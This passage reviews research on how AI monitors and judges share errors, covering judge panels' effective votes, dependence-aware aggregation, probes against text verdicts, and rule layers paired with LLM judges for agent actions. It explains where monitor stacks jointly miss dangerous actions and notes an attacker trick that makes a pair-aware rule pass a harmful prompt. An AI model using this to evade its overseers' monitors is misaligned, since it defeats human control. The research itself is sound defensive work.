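Suppose two models with 90% accuracy agree on 88% of four-option questions, and two with 50% accuracy agree on 60%. If every model puts all its probability on one option, the agreement expected from accuracy alone is 81.3% for the first pair and 33.3% for the second. The first pair's similarity score is therefore 0.36 and the second's is 0.40, so the second pair is slightly more similar even though it agrees less often.

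Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to the models separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

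A judge model can favour related models even when it doesn't identify which model wrote an answer. If the judge would give a certain wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as correct whenever another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overrated most models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer.

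The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. All of these models are now old, and the comparison cannot show what causes the similarity.

### Nine judges, about two votes

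In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent judges a panel of nine language models was equivalent to. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. For the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people.

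The calculation starts from the variance of an average. If k judges have independent error records, each with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k. If every pair of records has correlation φ, the variance is σ²·(1 + (k − 1)·φ)/k. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ̄)

where φ̄ is the average correlation over all pairs. On MNLI it was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96. Adding further judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

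| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

An operator would need correct labels to know which judge is best, so the result in the third row is not always achievable. But the panel did not beat that result, which shows that the other eight judges added little.

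Effective votes describe an average, whereas an any-alarm rule fails only when every judge is wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. The average judge was wrong on 32.5%, so two independent judges would both have been wrong on about 106 items and three on about 34. By this count too, the panel was equivalent to between two and three independent judges. Agreement was also weak evidence of a correct verdict, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which they were unanimous.

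Some of these items have no clear answer, and the 100 human labels can be used to check how much this matters. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, only slightly more than on the full set. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This lowered the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so human disagreement explains little of the correlation. But an item can be clear to people and hard for every language model. Eckhardt and Lee would call that shared difficulty, but in the shuffling test it counts as dependence between the judges.

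Human disagreement matters more for the 51 items that every judge on the panel got wrong. Thirty-six came from the most disputed third of the dataset, and on 22, fewer than half of the people supported the answer counted as correct, so it is questionable to call the judges wrong on those. People's errors also overlap, though less than the judges' do. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

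Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs within a family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families gave the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel. Correlations varied much more between individual pairs, even when both pairs combined different families. The correlation was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The three models were about equally accurate, yet the formula for the joint miss rate, applied to all errors, implies that both judges were wrong on 23% of items in the first pair and 14% in the second.

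Rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the panel equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Varying the instructions within a panel may be more useful. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that panels rating sentiment and toxicity had less bias when their members also differed in other settings. Adding a second judge brought the largest improvement, and each further judge brought less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise concludes that jury size matters less than the dependence between members' errors.

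### Using the pattern of agreement

Giving better judges in Kohli's panel more weight, based on their accuracy or on error rates estimated without correct labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset but gave lower accuracy than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

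Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success by treating the pattern of agreement as evidence. Their model gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote yes together, and lets both depend on the true label. The best rule then flags a case when

b₀ + Σ aⱼ·Jⱼ + Σ bⱼₖ·Jⱼ·Jₖ ≥ 0

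where Jⱼ is 1 if judge j flags the case and 0 if not, and the second sum runs over all pairs. If the pairwise tendencies are the same for both labels, the pair terms vanish and the best rule is a weighted vote, with weights that discount redundant judges. Otherwise no weighted vote can match it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with three judges, two of which tend to agree on one label and disagree on the other. For example, suppose judges B and C both react to alarming words, so they tend to raise false alarms together. They usually disagree on harmful prompts because B mainly detects violence and C mainly detects fraud.

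| Verdicts of B and C | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flags | 78% | 5% |
| Exactly one flags | 4% | 80% |
| Both flag | 18% | 15% |

Judges B and C each flag 55% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, and they both flag the same prompt in 15% of harmful cases and 18% of harmless ones. Judge A flags 70% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, independently of B and C within each group. Half of all prompts are harmful. If B and C flag a prompt that A clears, a majority vote blocks it. But this combination occurs for 14.4% of harmless prompts (0.80 × 0.18) and 4.5% of harmful ones (0.30 × 0.15), so the chance that the prompt is harmful is only 24%. Treating the three judges as independent would give 74%. If B alone flags a prompt, the majority passes it, although the chance that it is harmful is 88%. Over all prompts, majority voting is right 76% of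 the time, compared with 91% for the best rule for combining the three verdicts.

Adding judges does not necessarily close such a gap. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, even if every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep making errors however many are added, while the error of the best rule falls to zero. In their construction, the judges almost all vote the same way on harmful cases, and sometimes that shared vote is wrong. They agree less on harmless cases. A majority vote fails whenever the shared vote is wrong, but a rule based on how strongly the judges agree, whichever way they vote, can still identify the case as harmful.

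They tested the method with ten judges, estimating the tendencies from the judges' votes on 1,000 to 3,000 cases without correct labels.

| Accuracy with ten judges | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Dependence-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a news summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

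The gains are large, so Kohli's pessimism about aggregation applies to the methods Kohli tried, none of which let the correlations between judges depend on the true label. However, the gains are measured mainly against other voting rules, not against the best single judge, which Kohli's panels rarely beat. On the toxicity task, the judges' developer also mattered more than in Kohli's data. The estimated tendency of two judges to vote together on this task was between 0.44 and 0.57 within a developer's family and 0.30 across families.

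The pair terms give attackers a weakness to exploit that an any-alarm rule does not have. In the three-judge example, the rule would stop a harmful prompt that only B flags. But if the attacker adds an alarming word that makes C flag it too, the rule treats the double alarm as false and lets the prompt through.

### Letting a minority reject

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied language-model judges that accept invalid work too readily. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

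The aim was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for a single judge and 14.8 for a majority vote. It fell to 2.8 points when four objections were enough to reject a piece of feedback. Much of the difference between the two voting rules comes from the 9.7% of cases in which judges gave no usable verdict, which the majority rule in effect counted as objections. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts, the majority vote's largest error was 4.8 points, which is the fairer figure to compare with 2.8.

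A minority veto suits agreeable judges because their objections are much more informative than their approvals. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback is only about 1.3 times as likely to approve valid feedback as invalid feedback, but about six times as likely to object to invalid feedback as to valid feedback. If 14 such judges erred independently, at least four would object to 48% of invalid items and 0.2% of valid ones. A majority vote, which takes seven objections to reject an item, would catch only 4% of invalid items.

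The real panel's errors were not independent. A veto triggered by four objections caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid feedback. It still overestimated the share of valid feedback by only about one point, because the invalid feedback it missed (about 5.2% of all feedback) was nearly offset by the valid feedback it rejected (about 4.2%). That is accurate enough for comparing models, but this offsetting doesn't help a judge that has to stop an AI agent's harmful actions. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels.

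Rejecting an item whenever any judge objected would have caught about 74% of the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges missed the other 26%. But it would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, since only 58% of it had every judge's approval. A different kind of check might catch some of the remaining invalid items while rejecting less valid feedback. About a fifth of the invalid feedback referred to code that did not exist in the student's program, and a simple text rule could flag feedback that names variables or functions missing from the program. Jain and colleagues did not try this, and its value would depend on how many of those items the judges had already caught.

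## Two models checking the same claims, by text and by probe

The judges on a panel give their verdicts in text, whereas a probe reads a model's activations. Two models can reach the same wrong answer through different internal computations, so their probes might share fewer mistakes than their answers do. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Both models in a pair judged the same claims, and a joint miss was a false claim that both accepted.

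The claims came from five datasets: short statements of fact (Geometry of Truth), answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), conclusions that may not follow from a premise (RTE), and claims about whether a film review is positive (IMDB). In total, there were 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

For the text verdict, the researchers asked each model whether a claim was true and used the probability it gave to "Yes". For the probe verdict, they trained two types of linear probe on each model's final layer. A mass-mean probe scores a claim along the line between the average activation for true claims and the average for false claims. A logistic probe uses logistic regression to find a direction that separates the two groups.

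### Text answers against probes

On average, 30.2% of false claims got a yes from both models in a pair when they answered in text at their ordinary thresholds, partly because the models are biased towards yes. The table gives the results after the researchers removed that bias by matching the text thresholds to the probes. The identity for the joint miss rate splits each total into the overlap expected from independent errors and the overlap added by correlation.

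| Share of false claims that both accept | If errors were independent | Added by correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Text answers, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Mass-mean probes had 4.2 percentage points fewer joint misses than text answers, mostly because each probe had fewer misses on its own. The first column, which depends only on the error rates, accounts for 3.9 of those points. The correlation between errors averaged 0.28 for the mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the text answers, a difference within the margin of error. For logistic probes, the correlation was clearly higher than for text, by 0.12.

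The comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled claims in the same dataset, while the models answered in text without that training. The models also had to answer in one word, whereas a deployed judge would usually get detailed instructions and room to reason.

The gain varied a lot between datasets. Mass-mean probes cut joint misses from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA and from 20.7% to 12.9% on RTE. They made no clear difference on Geometry of Truth and did slightly worse than text on BoolQ. TruthfulQA left the most room for improvement. On the half of its claims where each model's text answer was most confident, the models were wrong 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 26% on the other datasets.

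### Pairing models from different families

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 with logistic probes. Joint misses changed little, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic probes.

A small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation between two models' errors. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The joint miss rate, the share of false claims that both accept, is then 9.8% (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.16). Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, the joint miss rate is back at 9.8%.

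The two kinds of pair did differ in accuracy in the experiment. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these less accurate than average models made the cross-family pairs look worse. Among the other three families, both kinds of pair were about equally accurate. There, pairing models across families lowered joint misses from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and left them at 8.4% with logistic probes. The reduction with mass-mean probes was no longer statistically reliable among models of similar size.

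The least correlated pair can jointly accept many more false claims than the best pair. On Geometry of Truth, the least correlated pair jointly accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. Both times, the least correlated pair consisted of weaker probes. Joint misses also varied far more between individual pairs than between model families. On RTE, they ranged from 3.2% to 29.0% across pairs, so an operator would learn more by testing particular pairs than by choosing models by family.

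Research on combining models' answers has found the same trade-off. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reports that diversity improves results when the models' quality stays the same, but that searching for diverse models can bring in poor ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers and also found that diversity helps when quality is matched. But pairwise correlations underestimated how often large groups of models fail together. On a mathematics test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

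### The missing mixed pair

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of text answers with pairs of probes, but did not pair one model's text answer with another model's probe, so their results do not show whether mixing the two kinds helps. They also did not sort the text answers or probes by how much they relied on shortcuts, so even a mixed pair would not necessarily have combined a shortcut-reliant monitor with a shortcut-avoiding one.

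The identity gives a rough estimate of how weakly text and probe errors would have to be correlated for a mixed pair to beat two probes. Suppose a text answer accepts 30% of false claims and a probe accepts 23%, roughly as the first two rows of the table imply. Two such probes with an error correlation of 0.28 would both accept 10.2% of false claims. A mixed pair would do better only if the correlation between text and probe errors were below about 0.17. At a correlation of 0.25, both members of the mixed pair would accept 11.7%, which is better than two text answers (about 14%) but worse than two probes.

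Other researchers have combined text answers and probes on the same model. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, took a weighted average of the text and probe probabilities for two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with weights chosen on 500 labelled examples from each of three datasets. The combination beat the probe alone in four of the six pairings of model and dataset. On science questions, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.7% for one model and from 88.6% to 90.5% for the other. The remaining two gains were at most 0.3 points. Most disagreements between the text answer and the probe occurred where one of them was unsure.

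Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked how much a model's activations add to a detector that already uses the prompt, the answer's text, the model's token probabilities and the consistency of its repeated answers. They tested one model with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion on two cybersecurity tasks. The detector had to catch invented identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses in the first task, and wrong multiple-choice answers in the second.

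| AUROC for the Llama model | Activations alone | Other signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifiers | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Wrong multiple-choice answers | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 |

Activations alone scored higher on the first task than on the second, but adding them to the other signals raised the score by only 0.004 on the first task, compared with 0.039 on the second. The other signals were already close to a perfect score on the first task. The two gains closed similar shares of the remaining gap to 1, about 14% and 17%. A probe's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it would add to a stack. The gains might be larger on attacks, where *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and a text classifier complement each other.

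*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the distinction between shortcut-reliant and shortcut-avoiding monitors. It trained two kinds of probe on three small models' answers to trivia questions. The ordinary probe learned directly which answers were right, so it could use cues such as an answer's length. The other probe saw each answer followed by "True" or "False" and learned to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer alone nor the word alone could predict the label.

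For two of the three models, the ordinary probe had a higher AUROC on familiar questions than the probe that could not use answer cues. For Llama, the scores were 0.752 and 0.687. On two new datasets, the ordinary probe had the lower AUROC in five of six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11. The probes read activations at different positions in the text, which may explain part of the difference. Bhandari and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe but did not combine them. An operator could build both from one model and count the wrong answers that both miss.

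### Contradictions as proof of shared error

Disagreement between two models is a useful warning that requires no correct labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), an earlier paper by Gorbett and Jana, found that disagreement identifies wrong answers better than one model's own uncertainty does. But in the later experiments, the two models' mass-mean probes disagreed on an average of only 43% of the false claims that the better probe accepted, and both accepted the rest. With logistic probes, the average was 39%.

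Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some of this shared error exists without knowing which claims are false. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask a model about each separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

A model that accepts the false claim in a pair may also accept the true one, which is a contradiction (A). Or it may reject the true one, which the researchers call a flip (F). The joint miss rate for two models is therefore

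P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

Counting the first term requires no labels, and it gives a lower bound on the joint miss rate. In one example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The check therefore proves that the joint miss rate is at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%.

The other four errors go undetected because they are consistent. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is as consistent as one that does the reverse. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of unlabelled verdicts can raise the bound without assumptions about which claims are true. Swapping which claim in such a pair is true would turn a shared error into a shared success without changing any verdict. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025)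 also notes that logic alone can never show that classifiers are wrong when they agree.

The share of joint misses that the check can prove depends heavily on how the researchers set up the text answers and probes. TruthfulQA is absent below because its answers have no natural opposites.

| Share of joint misses proved | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers, ordinary threshold | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
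| Text answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probes trained on one claim per pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Mass-mean probes trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The high figures in the first row partly reflect the models' tendency to answer yes, which makes them accept both claims. Training a probe on both claims of each pair teaches it to accept one and reject the other, so more of its errors become flips. On BoolQ, 73% of the joint misses by probes trained this way were flips by both. Two monitors with a low rate of contradictions may therefore still share many errors.

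The guarantee also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true. An operator could ask a monitor whether a request is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless. But for a borderline request, neither description may be clearly right, so if the monitor accepted both, that would not prove it had made an error.

Consistent errors are common in more advanced models too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions in several versions, including rewordings, translations and reordered options. Of 2,014 wrong results, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, a common cut-off for trusting an answer. In more than three-quarters of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only consistent answers still lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

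The two models also shared many of these errors. Of 4,264 items that both answered, both were wrong on 282, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of those 282. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) likewise found that confident errors recur across providers more often than expected by chance.

### Finding the shared errors

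Gorbett and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both models' activations to find the claims on which the two models share an error. The classifier took the claims that both probes had accepted and ranked them by how likely they were to be false. On held-out claims from the same dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.82 with mass-mean probes and 0.73 with logistic ones. On Geometry of Truth, a reviewer who checked the top tenth of the ranking would have found 78% of the errors that two mass-mean probes shared.

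A classifier that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Ranking the claims by the two models' logistic probes, which were trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better still and reached 0.90. The best way to find errors shared by two weak probes was therefore to use more accurate probes, and an operator who had those could use them as the monitors instead.

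The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, its average AUROC was 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic probes. On Geometry of Truth, the share of errors in the top tenth of the ranking fell from 78% to 38%. With mass-mean probes, the ranking was worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations, so reviewers following it would have found fewer errors than by checking claims at random.

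A simpler score ranked claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to its threshold. It reached 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. But the probes were trained on the dataset under test, which gave them an advantage over the classifier trained on other datasets.

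## A rule layer combined with language-model judges for agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, counted how often a monitor that matches text and one that reads for meaning missed the same cases. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as shell commands, database queries and changes to cloud accounts. According to their labels, a monitor should block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180.

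The rule layer has 174 text patterns and comes from AgentTrust, an open-source program that checks an agent's actions before they run. The rules rely on surface text by design, but the program first undoes common disguises, such as a command split into pieces. Yang reported in *AgentTrust* (May 2026) that the rules' miss rate on one collection of actions rose from 6.4% to 15.7% without this step.

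The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A judge can consider where a command sends data or how much it deletes, which a pattern for alarming words can't. But nobody had trained these judges to ignore surface cues, and Yang did not test them by changing the wording while keeping the meaning. The experiment therefore pairs a clearly shortcut-reliant monitor with judges that may also rely on shortcuts.

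The actions came from three collections. Yang's project had used the first, with 300 actions, to tune the rules. Its team wrote the second, with 630, after freezing a version of the rules, then added rules for some of the cases that version missed. The third has 189 actions, mostly about cloud services and software deployment, which the rules were not written for. These serve as the shifted cases, though the shift is in the subject of the actions, not in the meaning of a particular cue.

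### What the pairs missed

A monitor could allow an action, warn about it, block it, or send it to a person for review. Sending a dangerous action for review counts as a catch under lenient scoring and a miss under strict scoring. A warning on a dangerous action is a miss under both, because the action still runs.

| Share of 560 dangerous actions missed | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
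| Rule layer | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Haiku | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Opus | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| Sonnet | 17.0% | 19.1% |

On the lenient count, 7 of the 560 dangerous actions (1.3%) were missed by both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Opus and Haiku both missed 29 (5.2%), compared with an expected 1.1%. Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, the rules caught 52 and Haiku caught 30, even though Haiku was more accurate than the rules.

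The other pairs followed the same pattern. On the strict count, the error correlation φ was between −0.03 and 0.05 for the rules and each judge, and between 0.33 and 0.60 for pairs of judges. There were 19 actions that all four judges missed, and the rules caught 17 of them. The rules plus any single judge missed between 7 and 14 actions, fewer than the four judges together.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

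Yang summarises each stack by the number of independent monitors that would produce the same joint miss rate. This number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the monitors' own miss rates, which for two monitors is √(p₁·p₂). If the errors are independent, the joint miss rate is g² for two monitors and n is 2.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119. The joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06. For Opus and Haiku, n is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. Unlike Kohli's effective votes, n fits the any-alarm rule.

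On the strict count, two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers and four were worth 1.65. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09.

The lowest possible value of n is usually above 1. If the rules had missed everything that Opus missed, adding them would have caught nothing more, but n would still have been 1.06. This minimum rises as the monitors' miss rates diverge. Across all 560 actions, it was at most 1.17 for any pair on the strict count, so it hardly affects that comparison. On the lenient count, it reached 1.41 for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet.

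The measure also does not reflect accuracy. Two independent monitors that each miss half of all dangerous actions score a perfect 2, yet a quarter of those actions get past both. An operator therefore needs the joint miss rate as well.

The rules paired with a judge were still worth more layers than two judges when the judges changed substantially. Yang collected the Anthropic judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions. An older version of Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions on the lenient count and flagged 76 harmless ones, while the newer version in the main test missed 95 and flagged 4. The rules plus one judge were still worth 1.88 to 2.18 layers, and two judges 1.20 to 1.37. Yang also tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the collections, where it was worth 1.83 layers with the rules and at most 1.34 with any other judge.

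### Cloud-related actions

The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in the cloud collection (52.9%), compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections. Yang's published scores are enough to calculate how many dangerous actions in the cloud collection each pair missed on the strict count.

| Average share of dangerous actions that both missed | Two familiar collections (473) | Cloud collection (87) |
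|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Two judges | 7.6% | 2.9% |

On the cloud actions, adding a second judge therefore helped more than adding the rules, although the numbers are small. Pairs of judges missed between one and six of these actions, while one judge with the rules missed between one and seven.

This reversal does not show up in the layer measure. The rules and Sonnet score 1.75 on the cloud actions, which looks close to independence, but the rules caught only one of the six dangerous actions that Sonnet missed. Because the rules missed so much more than Sonnet did, this pair could not have scored below 1.64.

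The cloud actions also help explain why the rules and judges looked independent overall. On the lenient count, the rules missed 29 of the 473 familiar actions and 46 of the 87 cloud actions, while Opus missed 58 and 1. If their errors had been independent within each group, they would have shared about four misses in total. They shared seven, slightly fewer than the eight expected from their overall miss rates. Their errors probably overlapped a little within each group, but their opposite weaknesses offset this overlap in the overall count.

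This is the negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's model, and it depends on the mix of cases. Cloud actions made up 16% of the dangerous actions in the test. An operator whose agents worked only on cloud accounts would get little from these rules. If the agents never used cloud accounts, the operator would lose the benefit of the rules and the judges having opposite weaknesses.

Yang also ran the rules and the three Anthropic judges on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code from another research team. Of the 558 shell scripts on which all three judges gave verdicts, the rules missed 431 on the strict count, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. Yang scored each pair of monitors on a scale from 0, where the weaker monitor adds nothing, to 1, where their errors are independent. Pairs of the rules and one judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

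Although the rules were the more independent partner, they and the best judge would both miss about 53% or 54% of the scripts if their score is in the range for the rule pairs. The judge alone would miss 60%. Some of these misses may have been warnings. The collection has no harmless scripts, so it can't be used to measure how often the monitors would raise false alarms.

### Better rules that caught nothing new

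Yang measured what a monitor adds to a stack by counting the dangerous actions that the monitor catches and three judges all miss. The table shows the sum of these counts over the four possible groups of three judges, so one action can count several times.

| Monitor added to three judges | Own miss rate, strict count | Further catches, strict count | Further catches, lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
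| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The rules and a fourth judge had similar miss rates, but on the strict count the rules caught four times as many of the actions that three judges missed. On the lenient count the difference was smaller, and 22 of the rules' 31 catches came from the one group without GPT-5.5.

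The extra cloud rules lowered the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but added no new catches to the stack. On the strict count, they caught 15 more cloud actions, but each of the four judges had already caught all 15. Judged by the rule layer's score alone, the new rules would have looked like clear progress. Yang warns against concluding that better rules are always redundant, because this was only one set of rules and nearly all of its new catches came from one collection.

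In a second report titled *AgentTrust* (Yang, June 2026), the extra rules raised the share of correct verdicts from 40% to 70% on actions involving cloud permissions and passwords. The share stayed at 29% for databases, 50% for software packages and 59% for monitoring tools. An Opus judge scored 86%, 80% and 78% on those three categories, respectively.

Yang argues that no set of text patterns can handle such actions, because the same command can send either usage statistics or stolen passwords. The results are consistent with this but do not prove it, since eight categories contain only 189 actions between them and someone else might write better rules. In one of Yang's examples, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief type the same command to read a stored password. A judge that sees only the command can't tell them apart either, so it needs other information, such as what the user asked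 the agent to do.

### Sending an action to a person

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, while the other judges each sent between 2 and 17 and the rules sent 3. On the lenient count it missed 8 actions, which made it by far the most accurate judge. On the strict count it missed 55, slightly fewer than Opus.

Yang lists five conclusions as reversing with the choice of count, though some changed only in degree, such as an advantage that halved. The lenient count favored GPT-5.5 in all five. Under that count, adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges appeared to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but 8 of those were referrals. Its errors also looked much less correlated with the other judges' errors.

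The lenient count is right only if a person reviews each referral before the action runs and decides correctly. Yang had no data on human reviewers. A monitor that referred every action would score perfectly on the lenient count but leave every decision to people. Evaluators who don't know how referrals will be handled should therefore publish both counts, as Yang did.

### False alarms

Haiku flagged 18 of the 379 harmless actions, Opus 16 and Sonnet 4. Yang's reports together imply that the rules flagged 20, including 13 of the 58 harmless cloud actions (22.4%). On the cloud collection, the rules were therefore unreliable both at catching harmful actions and at leaving harmless ones unflagged.

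The rules and the judges flagged almost entirely different harmless actions. Outside the tuning collection, the rules had 17 false alarms, and each of the four main judges shared at most one of them. If an alarm from either monitor were enough to flag an action, the rules and Opus together would flag between 32 and 36 of the 379 harmless actions, or 8.4% to 9.5%. Opus and Haiku together would flag at most 34, and fewer if their false alarms overlapped. Yang did not compare these combinations at the same false-alarm rate, so part of the rules' advantage over a second judge could come from accepting more false alarms.

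Yang's May report directly measured an any-alarm combination of the rules and an older DeepSeek judge. The judge checked every action that the rules did not block, and the more severe of the two verdicts applied.

| | Dangerous actions missed, 300 / 630 actions | Harmless actions flagged, 300 / 630 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5.4% / 6.4% | 2.3% / 2.1% |
| Judge | 2.3% / 1.7% | 7.5% / 3.2% |
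| Both, any alarm | 0.8% / 0.3% | 9.0% / 4.8% |

The percentages imply that the two monitors shared only one false alarm in each collection. Adding the rules to the judge caught seven more dangerous actions across the two collections and flagged five more harmless ones. That is a good tradeoff where a missed action could destroy data. But dangerous actions outnumbered harmless ones in the larger collection, so the tradeoff would be much worse where nearly all actions are harmless. The false alarms include warnings, which interrupt work less than blocks do.

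The rules took about two milliseconds per action, while the judge took more than a second.

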